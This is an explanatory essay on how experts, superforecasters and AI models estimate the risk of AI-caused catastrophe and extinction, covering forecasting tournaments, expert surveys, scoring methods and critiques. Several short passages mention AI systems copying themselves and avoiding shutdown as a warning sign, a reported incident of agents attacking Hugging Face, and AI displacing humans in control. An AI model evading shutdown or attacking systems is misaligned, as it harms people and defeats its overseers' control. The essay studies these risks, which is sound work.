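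Some researchers also quit. Coxon urged others to consider whether to stay quiet or call for different conditions. If many worried researchers quit, those who remained would be less worried on average, and a staff survey would show less concern although nothing had become safer. Fortune reports that Huang thinks AI doomers "ought to stop working on" the technology. If they all did, he could truthfully tell the public that nobody who builds AI is worried about it, but only because the worried people had left.

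Because professions select for certain opinions, an opinion is more informative when it goes against the speaker's profession. A worried builder or a calm safety researcher holds a view that their career would tend to filter out. Coxon's worry is therefore somewhat more informative than Hubinger's, although Hubinger knows far more about alignment. For the same reason, a safety researcher's calm would be more informative than Huang's.

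### "If they believed it, they would stop"

Many people found it outrageous that Hubinger could put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10% and still go to work the next morning. Cal Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* expresses this outrage in its title. Some sceptics argue that nobody would help build something they thought had a 10% chance of killing their own children, so people who keep building it can't really believe the risk is that high.

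People who keep building AI despite its dangers usually say that somebody less careful would build it instead. Marks gave this as one reason companies continue, along with commercial pressure. Suppose an engineer puts the chance of extinction at 12% if her company stops and at 10% if it continues, because it is more careful than its rivals. She can sincerely believe in a 10% risk and still think she is making the world safer by staying. The Next Web calls this a trap rather than hypocrisy, since everyone involved may believe in the danger while nobody thinks they can escape it alone.

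So researchers who keep working on AI aren't necessarily insincere. But the reply is also very convenient for people who enjoy their jobs and earn a lot from them. If the engineer's company actually speeds up the race and raises the risk from 12% to 13%, then by her own reasoning she should leave. Her decision depends on a difference of a few percentage points that nobody can measure. Kokotajlo thinks senior people at the companies have "convinced themselves that they are the good guys". People at several companies could use the same excuse, though at most one company can be the most careful.

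Irving doesn't accept that the companies are trapped. He says they exaggerate how much of the problem is coordination and "could just stop unilaterally". Whether stopping would help depends on how far behind the next company is and how careful it would be. A company that believed it was trapped should at least press for binding limits on everyone, including itself, and avoid provoking its rivals into going faster. The companies' record that September was mixed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, publicly supported voluntary slowdowns and binding rules, but OpenAI had begun training a significantly more powerful model on August 28, and both OpenAI and Anthropic released new models during the month.

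The objection is also much weaker against safety researchers than against builders. Hubinger's job is to reduce the danger he describes, and if he resigned, Anthropic would presumably keep building with less knowledge of how its models might fail. Christiano joined OpenAI's board because he thought he could reduce the risk there, and said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices. Someone who works on pretraining makes AI more capable, so their argument for staying depends almost entirely on what rivals would do. Coxon did that work and gave it up, as the sceptics say a believer would. He told the audience at Stanford that he might go back, and that he still wasn't sure he had been right to leave, because he might have achieved more by staying to do safety research.

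## How well AI experts and forecasters have predicted so far

Anyone can compare a dated prediction with what happened, whereas outsiders can't determine what Coxon or Huang really believes. Goldman thought a track record might be the best evidence a novice can get, because checking one takes no expertise. AI experts have been predicting AI progress with dates and probabilities for about a decade, and enough of those dates have passed to begin scoring the predictions.

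### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It takes the probability someone gave to an event, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and squares the result. Suppose one forecaster gave an 80% chance of rain, another gave 60%, and it rained:

(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04

(0.6 − 1)² = 0.16

Lower scores are better, so the bolder forecaster wins. If the day had stayed dry, the bolder forecaster would have scored 0.64 and the other 0.36. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens.

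Because the score squares each error, forecasters can expect to do best by reporting the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who thinks rain is 80% likely can expect an average score of 0.16 if she says 80%, but a worse 0.20 if she exaggerates to 100% or hedges to 60%. Over many questions, forecasters also score better if they are calibrated, meaning that events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time.

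This scoring method can't usefully assess a single forecast of extinction. If humanity survives, someone who gave extinction a 10% chance scores 0.01 and someone who gave it 0.1% scores 0.000001. Both scores are almost perfect, and if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to calculate them. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who did much to make forecasting measurable, advises people to tie a prediction to something objective, set a deadline and wait. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that waiting is not a satisfactory way to test a prediction that everyone will die.

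Harford (2026) recalls in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that respected analysts in the 1980s disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. This led Tetlock to wonder what made them experts. Over nearly two decades he collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Many questions had three possible answers, such as more, less or no change. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he reported that the experts would have scored better by assigning each answer an equal probability. Events they had called impossible happened about 15% of the time. Specialists did hardly better than well-read people from other fields, and the famous ones tended to do worse than the obscure ones.

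Some people are much better at forecasting than others. In a forecasting tournament that American intelligence agencies funded from 2011, Tetlock and his colleagues picked out the most accurate 2% of entrants each year and called them superforecasters. Their skill lasted from one year to the next. Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters could tell what would and wouldn't happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. That is a large advantage, but forecasts about 2100 look much further ahead than 300 days.

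### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, Tetlock and others at the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to learn how 80 superforecasters and 89 subject experts judged threats to humanity, and whether they could change each other's minds. The experts specialized in AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate or existential risk in general.

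Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed the questions in teams drawn from their own group, and after that in mixed teams of experts and superforecasters. Finally, they read another team's arguments and could revise their answers again. The organisers paid for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Since they couldn't wait until 2100 to award the prizes, they also rewarded people for predicting the other participants' answers to the long-run questions.

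The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%, according to a post Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The participants exchanged millions of words over the summer, but their views barely converged, and they remained furthest apart on AI.

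This is surprising if both groups were weighing the same evidence. If superforecasters respected the experts' knowledge of AI and the experts respected superforecasters' records, the first group should have moved some way towards 3% and the second some way down. Each group apparently thought the other lacked something the question required. The experts could object that superforecasters knew too little about AI, the superforecasters could object that AI experts had no record of predicting disasters, and an outsider could accept both objections.

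Selection probably widened the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The organisers also found it hard to recruit and keep experts, and 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. Experts willing to spend months debating human extinction are unlikely to be typical of their profession. Still, the AI experts' 3% is lower than the 5% AI Impacts got from researchers in the same year, perhaps because AI Impacts' question included permanent disempowerment.

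### What the first answers showed

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* describes how both groups did. Four of the questions were about AI progress. Three of these were about scores on tests of competition mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and understanding long texts (QuALITY), and the fourth was about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the results AI later achieved.

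| Achievement | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts and superforecasters both expected slower progress than there was. The experts were less surprised but still did badly, with a Brier score of about 0.84 on the Olympiad question, against 0.95 for the superforecasters (lower is better). A forecast of 50% would have scored much better than either.

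By Bayes' rule, these results favour the experts over the superforecasters as guides to AI progress. On average, the experts had given the actual outcomes about 2.5 times the probability that the superforecasters had. Multiplying the ratios for the four questions would make the experts 65 times as credible, but that assumes the questions are independent. All four depended on the same improvement in language models, so anyone who underestimated it was likely to get all four wrong. The true figure must be much closer to 2.5 than to 65.

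On the questions about green technology, by contrast, superforecasters were closer than experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while experts had expected $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50. Machines took 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the air that year, while experts had expected 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million. The climate and AI specialists were different people, but both groups had expected faster change in their own field than superforecasters did. Perhaps specialists generally expect their field to move quickly, and AI was the field where this turned out to be right.

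Across all 38 questions, experts answering in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose accuracy was at about the tournament's third percentile. But individual participants didn't beat the very simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual and probably slightly more accurate than predicting no change, but it didn't beat extending the trend.

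The success of the no-change rule is less reassuring than it seems, because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and predicting no change works well for those. The rule would also give human extinction a probability of zero, and that forecast would look correct until extinction happened.

Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The institute had hoped that the most accurate participants would share a view of the long-term risks, which would have shown the public whom to believe, but neither the worried nor the calm participants had better scores. With only 38 questions, few of them about AI, the analysis could easily have missed a modest relationship. Still, the result counts against the claim that good forecasters know there is nothing to fear.

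### The milestones in the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts' surveys provide a longer record. In 2016 the team asked several hundred researchers who had published at two leading conferences when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks. For some of these tasks, the table shows the date by which the researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do the task, and what happened.

| Task | Even odds by about | What happened |
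|---|---|---|
| Win at top-level poker | 2020 | Pluribus beat professionals in 2019 |
| Beat the best humans at the game Angry Birds | 2019 | Humans were still ahead |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | 2022 | No robot could |
| Write simple Python programs | 2024 | Language models could by 2021 |
| Write a school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 could by 2023 |
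| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | DeepSeek's model outscored them on a past paper in 2025 |

AI reached the milestones in language and mathematics earlier than predicted, in one case by about 25 years, but missed the predicted date for the one that required handling physical objects. Angry Birds fits this pattern less well because it is a video game and involves no physical objects.

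The errors in each direction roughly cancelled out at first. When Patrick Levermore scored the 2016 forecasts in early 2023, he found that the researchers had expected AI to reach about nine of the milestones by then. It had reached ten, though scoring the milestones takes judgement and a stricter scorer might have counted eight or nine. The researchers' Brier score was 0.21. Moving every forecast later by a factor of 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.26, and moving them earlier by the same factor, to 0.29. As a group, the researchers were about right on the pace of progress. But they knew much less about which tasks AI would master first, since 0.21 is only a little better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to everything.

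Since then, progress has more clearly been faster than forecast. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch without help. Coding agents were building such websites by 2025. The researchers' predictions about mathematics have needed the largest corrections, and the tournament's experts also underestimated AI's progress on the Olympiad.

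The forecasting record bears on extinction risk mainly through timing. If AI experts have tended to expect new capabilities later than they arrived, the dangerous capabilities they worry about may also arrive sooner than they think. That would leave less time to prepare, which would raise the risk if preparation time matters. The record doesn't show whether researchers are too worried or not worried enough about what such systems would do, because none of the 32 milestones was a disaster.

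### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute wanted to know why months of argument had changed so little. In April and May 2023 it brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and asked them to work out why they disagreed. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were concerned domain experts, whom the organisers found through effective altruists and the staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises the institute's findings, which appeared in 2024.

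Before eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. Afterwards, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. The debate may have caused little of even this small change, since many participants gave other reasons for it.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each side could also summarise the other's arguments well, so laziness and misunderstanding are poor explanations for the stalemate. Both groups thought powerful AI was likely this century. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

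The organisers traced much of the disagreement to four questions:

1. how long it will take for AI to go far beyond human abilities in every relevant field;
2. how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction;
3. whether killing every human would remain difficult even for a very advanced system;
4. how well society will respond to the danger.

These are similar to the four steps in the earlier example of the two builders, and here too the last two are mostly outside AI researchers' expertise.

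The two groups differed most strikingly on timing. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. They were much closer on the chance that AI would lead to extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, which the sceptics put at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. Many sceptics also regarded their own estimates for this century as worryingly high. Their 0.12% estimate is therefore not proof that superforecasters think AI is harmless.

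The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find AI systems capable of dangerous things such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who generally distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations, and its absence would reassure the concerned group. But the organisers calculated that settling one of the top cruxes would on average close only about 1.2 percentage points of the 22.7-point gap between the two groups. Economic effects and progress in many ordinary AI capabilities were weak cruxes.

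The rest of the disagreement seems to come from much more general expectations. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, as humans were for large mammals on most continents. The concerned group was also more willing to trust arguments with many steps. Both starting points are reasonable, and neither group could show that the other's was wrong.

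Another strong crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Following peers is sensible if they are well informed, but it makes the opinions within each group less independent.

### What the expert panel said in 2026

The institute now puts such questions to a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, several times a year. The panel began in June 2025 with 339 experts, including computer scientists, staff of AI companies, economists and policy specialists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the experts wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation in total and spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. That is nearly three times as long as AI Impacts' respondents took, though still short for a question like this.

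The panel's ninth survey ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. In it, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens at all, would happen by 2031. They most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

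For once, the superforecasters were more worried than the experts. Their low estimates of extinction reflect a disagreement with the experts about how bad things can get, not a general belief that AI is safe or a reluctance to predict that anything will go wrong.

The survey also asked about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert gave this a 2% chance of happening by 2100 if AI progresses slowly and is still only a capable assistant in 2030. The median rose to 10% if AI progresses rapidly and matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030. Both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. Some thought that smaller disasters would force governments to act before anything killed so many people.

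Without assuming any particular pace of progress, the experts gave a median estimate of 5% and the superforecasters gave 2.4%. The superforecasters' figure comes from Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article. It also reports that both groups' estimates roughly doubled when they assumed rapid progress. That would put the superforecasters' estimate near 5% in the rapid scenario, compared with the experts' 10%.

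These figures can fairly be compared with the 2022 tournament's forecasts of AI killing 10% of humanity, which used the same five-year definition. The 3% and 0.38% from 2022 are not comparable because they were forecasts of extinction.

| AI kills more than 10% of people by | AI experts, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2022 | Panel experts, 2026 | Superforecasters, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
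| 2050 | 5% | 0.73% | 2% | 0.88% |
| 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 5% | 2.4% |

The gap between experts and superforecasters has narrowed since 2022, when the experts' estimate for 2100 was more than five times the superforecasters'. It is now about twice as high. Almost all of the change comes from a lower estimate by the experts, probably because the institute asked different people, not because AI experts have become less worried. The 2022 group was small and had close ties to effective altruism, while the 2026 panel is much larger and includes economists. If the change in panel explains the drop, part of the 2022 gap reflected the views of one kind of expert, not of experts in general.

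The superforecasters' figures are harder to explain away, because the institute drew both groups from the same kind of people. By 2026 they knew they had badly underestimated AI's progress, yet they hardly changed their estimate for 2100, though they raised the one for 2030 tenfold, to one in a thousand. This is consistent with what the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had said in advance, that progress in ordinary capabilities wouldn't move them much, though critics could still call it stubborn. Differences this small are also hard to measure, since people give much lower figures when they have to answer in the form "1 in X".

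The experts' 10% depends on rapid progress, and the panel's forecasts of how likely that is may be unreliable. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, objects that an earlier survey asked panellists to predict how the panel would later describe AI's progress, then reported their answers as probabilities of slow or rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording but said its main findings were unaffected. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that experts and superforecasters tend to agree on most questions about AI progress, and that where they disagree, the experts usually expect more progress.

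The panel also answered a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. That incident was the kind of real-world demonstration that sceptics had said would affect their views, though they had in mind systems that copy themselves and avoid shutdown. Nobody can say whether it changed their views until the institute repeats the question.

The closest thing to a more recent estimate comes from AI systems. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute asked four leading models a similar question on September 10, 2026. Their median forecasts were 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, both higher than the human experts' figures, and their answers for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. These forecasts deserve some attention because an AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's test that July. But that test consists of questions that can be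 settled soon, so the models' record has the same limitation as the superforecasters'. The models were also trained on much of what worried people have written about AI, so their forecasts are hardly independent evidence.

### Weighting experts by test questions

When experts disagree, analysts can average their estimates without weighting them equally. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, developed a method that gives the most weight to the experts who do best on test questions. Analysts have used it for nuclear accidents, volcanoes and melting ice sheets, where people have to make decisions before better data is available.

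Each expert answers perhaps ten or twenty questions from their own field to which the analyst, but not the expert, knows the answers. For each question, the expert gives a low number that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle number that it is equally likely to be above or below, and a high number that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. If the expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true values should fall below the low number, 45% between the low and middle numbers, 45% between the middle and high numbers, and 5% above the high number. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. The expert's weight is this score multiplied by a second score, which is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower and therefore more informative.

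Cooke's method gives very little weight to experts whose ranges are narrow but miss the true value too often. Suppose that two experts each answer twenty questions. For the first, the true values fall 1, 9, 9 and 1 into the four ranges, which is the expected split, so her calibration score is 1. For the second, they fall 5, 5, 5 and 5. Half of them are outside a range that should have contained 90%, so his score is about 0.0001. Even if his ranges are narrow enough to count as twice as informative as hers, his weight is only about 0.0002 times hers. When researchers have tested the method on questions left out of the weighting, it has usually done better than weighting all experts equally.

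Nobody can apply this method fully to the tournament, but a rough version shows how much it could change an outsider's estimate. If she counts the two groups equally, she would put extinction by 2100 at about 1.7%, halfway between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%. If she weights them by the probability they gave to AI's actual progress, which favours the experts by 2.5 to 1, she gets about 2.25%. If she used the questions about hydrogen and carbon capture instead, the superforecasters would gain weight and the figure would fall. Her choice of test questions determines which group she trusts more, but it changes her estimate by less than a change in survey wording changes the answers.

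Cooke's method therefore depends on test questions that resemble the real one. A volcanologist might be tested on past eruptions and then asked about the next one. For AI, most questions with known answers are about capabilities. Doing well on them should give a person's view of the risk some weight, because someone who predicted language models probably understands the technology better, and a dangerous system has to exist before it can do harm. But capabilities are the first of the four steps. In the tournament, people who were better at short-term questions were about as worried about the long term as everyone else, so there is no evidence so far that the skill carries over.

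Some of the panel's questions are more directly about harm. Reported losses from cybercrime in the United States were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress was slow and $31 billion if it was rapid. The FBI's next figures will provide an early test of these forecasts. Experts and superforecasters also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. This question tests whether they can predict society's response. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count as restricting an initial release because Anthropic had already released them.

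Harford thinks we might well learn something about larger risks from smaller losses, and this seems the most promising way to give the later steps a track record. Its weakness is that small disasters may have different causes. Someone could correctly predict every power cut and bank theft of the next decade and still be wrong about whether AI systems will turn against their makers, or whether a disaster that killed millions would go on to kill everyone. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, when the institute plans to check again whether the better forecasters are the more worried ones. By then it will have eight years of results on AI's progress, but still none on the last step unless a disaster of that scale has happened.

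## What a probability is worth when it cannot be tested

An outsider who hears that researchers put the risk of extinction at 5% can't check how their earlier extinction forecasts turned out, because none has a result. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) conclude in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore such numbers, though they don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise.

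### No reference class, no theory and no score

Narayanan and Kapoor write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would take it seriously without evidence. They think governments have a special duty to ask for evidence because governments can impose a policy's burdens on other people. A state that restricts the release of open AI models, for example, owes a justification to everyone who would have used them. Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic: past cases, a theory, or the forecaster's own judgement.

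Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of a reference class, a group of similar drivers. For extinction by AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They admit that choosing a reference class always takes some intuition, but for car insurance the choice might change the estimate by 20%. With AI it can change the estimate far more, as it did for the two sides of the adversarial collaboration, who started from different precedents and ended with estimates of 20% and 0.12%.

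A good enough theory can replace past cases. Astronomers have no past case of an asteroid causing human extinction, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it needs about as much as the brain, but this assumption is much less certain than the physics of asteroids, and it does not help predict loss of control.

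Forecasters are then left with their own judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting numbers "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at the reasons forecasters gave, and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer. These included the ideas that an AI system might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and kill everyone by accident, or that it might look for resources in space and leave Earth alone.

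Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions, which might otherwise make up for a missing explanation, can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability. F reports it, and so does G, except that G never says less than 1%. G would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. But saying 1% about something that doesn't happen adds only 0.0001 to a Brier score, so the two score almost the same. If they answered different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that F would score better.

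The figure of a trillion questions overstates the problem. It comes mostly from luck on ordinary questions, which would cancel out if F and G answered the same ones. If every question was also about an event with a true probability below 1%, a rough calculation gives about 800 questions. So it is possible in principle to catch a forecaster who exaggerates rare dangers. It would be harder to find 800 independent rare dangers similar enough to extinction by AI for the result to carry over.

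When Narayanan and Kapoor republished the essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they wrote that the estimates had not become more rigorous. But both think forecasts of AI's abilities or economic effects can be useful, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

### The critics of September 2026

Wide publicity for Hubinger's 10% estimate brought new objections. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses, not facts, and that people's wishes influence them. In her book *Prophecy* she writes that predictions about AI vary widely "because we are clueless". The variation doesn't quite show that everyone is clueless, since some of the guesses could still be good, and Véliz herself thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. Her other objection,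 which would hold even if the forecasts were accurate, is that panic over them increases the danger, because frightened people may hand more power to anyone who promises safety.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable "to avoid the nature of religious arguments". No single outcome can falsify a 10% forecast, whether of rain or of extinction. Her objection works better against some of the arguments behind the forecasts. Soares, for example, argues that a self-improving AI would come up with strategies beyond human imagination, so the details of how it would kill people don't matter. If so, a biologist can't weaken his case by showing that a particular plague wouldn't work. Eric Xing, a professor at Carnegie Mellon with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, calls this handwaving. He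 accepts it in casual conversation but wants a chain of measurable evidence before anyone makes law.

Some reassuring claims also fail Khlaaf's test. Until superintelligent machines exist, nobody can check the claim that humans will always find a way to control them.

Harford asks what the numbers are for, and says that people also make predictions as small talk, to get attention or to build a reputation. Even an accurate forecast can be useless. He describes a mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't think seriously about whether that power would be in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. The forecast could have been perfect without helping the company. Similarly, an official who knows only that the risk from AI is 10% can't tell from that number whether to guard laboratories, power stations or the AI companies' own computers.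 Harford suspects that exchanging such estimates may be a way to avoid the serious conversations about AI.

### How little survival would prove

Waiting to see what happens is a very slow way to test these estimates. Suppose that one person puts the risk of extinction at 10% per decade and another at 0.1%. Ten years pass and humanity is still here. The first person gave this a probability of 90% and the second 99.9%, so the likelihood ratio is

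0.90 / 0.999 = 0.90

The outsider in the worked example had odds of 1 to 4 that the risk was 10% rather than 0.1%. If those figures are per decade, a decade of survival changes her odds to about 0.9 to 4 and lowers her estimate for the next decade from 2.08% to 1.92%. Humanity would have to survive for almost 290 years before the evidence favoured the lower figure by 20 to 1, assuming the risk stays constant.

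Looking at many dangers at once helps less than one might hope. Imagine 100 independent risks, and suppose that either all of them have a probability of 1% or all of them have a probability of 0.1%. If none of the disasters happens, the evidence favours the lower figure by

0.999¹⁰⁰ / 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.905 / 0.366 = 2.5

That is weaker evidence than one worried researcher provided in the original example. Exactly one disaster would favour the higher figure by only about 4 to 1. Favouring the lower figure by 20 to 1 would take about 330 independent risks to humanity with no disasters, and nobody has a list of that many.

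### The "1 in X" experiment

When people get no feedback on their estimates, the format of a question can change their answers greatly. Alongside the 2022 tournament, Karger and colleagues (2023) surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median probability was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw examples of improbable events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction were nearly six orders of magnitude lower, according to AI Impacts. A millionfold drop would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

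The follow-up both asked for odds and gave several examples of very improbable events, and readers who discussed the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about which change mattered. One thought the examples would lower answers more than the format would. Another expected much the same result with hardly any examples, because people usually see odds applied to things like winning the lottery. Percentages may instead push answers up, by making people think in whole numbers from 1 to 99.

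Grace doubts that this undermines her surveys of researchers, for several reasons. As far as she knows, the effect has appeared only once, and it is surprisingly large. Even if it is real, the lower answers may be no more reliable than the higher ones, since reading about lightning teaches people nothing about AI. She also argues that if comparing AI risk with other improbable events really changed people's beliefs, those who think more about AI risk should often cut their estimates drastically, because they would eventually make such comparisons themselves. Her survey showed no such drop.

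Her last argument is weaker than the others, since people may study the subject because they were already worried. The experiment tested the public, and the format probably had less influence on the tournament's experts, since most of them already had opinions about extinction. But many of AI Impacts' respondents had hardly thought about the question, which makes them more like the college graduates than the tournament's experts. Grace could settle much of this by asking a random half of her next sample to answer in the form "1 in X".

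### Every policy rests on a guess

Grace argues that governments can't do without these numbers, even if they are this unreliable, because rushing a technology and regulating it carefully are both bets on how large its benefits and harms will be, whether or not anyone writes the odds down. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) makes the same point about decisions in general. Grace thinks guesses from many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whichever official is in charge.

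In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, said that speakers at congressional hearings on AI assume the risk is large enough to matter but rarely say how large they think it is. He wants estimates published so that people can explain why their own are higher or lower. Economists have surveyed forecasters about inflation since the 1960s for a similar purpose. But he also said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

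Grace and Karger show that a government has to guess, but that doesn't make the experts' guess a good one. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a vague worry is more honest than a percentage, since officials tend to turn the percentage back into a vague worry. They note that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They say this is about a thousand times too high for an optimist, which implies that a suitable figure would be about 0.015%. So even they find it hard to discuss the subject without a number in mind.

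Narayanan and Kapoor also make a forecast when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader objected in a comment on the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. They answer in a footnote that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle for deciding what a government should do when it doesn't know the risk, but it doesn't help anyone estimate the risk.

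### Learning from smaller disasters

Forecasts of smaller harms can be tested while there is still time to use the result. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the expert panel gave a 62% chance of an AI-caused event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, and thought that such an event, if it happened, was equally likely to come before or after 2035. This implies a 31% chance by 2035, which is high enough for the outcome to be some evidence about the experts' judgement.

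It is hard to estimate the chance of an event that kills 800 million people from the frequency of events that kill 50. Suppose that AI accidents killing at least 100 people happened once a year, and that accidents became ten times rarer for every tenfold increase in deaths. An accident that killed at least 800 million would then happen about once in 8 million years. If accidents became only about three times rarer for each tenfold increase, it would happen about once in 2,800 years, and the chance of one in a century would be about 3.5% instead of 0.001%. Both assumptions could fit a few years of data on small accidents reasonably well.

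The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, doubts that the method would work for AI. AI has caused far fewer deaths than terrorism, so there is no good trend to extend. If there were one, it would probably give a very low probability of extinction from today's AI, but people are worried about future AI. Asteroid estimates don't have this problem because large asteroids obey the same physics as small ones.

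Warning signs other than deaths may be more useful. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration gave about a 1% chance that by 2030 evaluators would find AI systems able to copy themselves and avoid shutdown. Karger said that such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, so the public could check whether they revised it as he said. As with deaths, the absence of such a finding would hardly change the sceptics' minds, since they already expect evaluators not to find this.

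### Forecasts made by AI systems

Harford mentions one attempt to connect small disasters with large ones. The Forecasting Research Institute asks AI models to forecast harms ranging from a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage to the loss of a tenth of humanity. The institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) says the models repeat their forecasts every week. Each model searches the web, chooses what to read, and submits its probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources.

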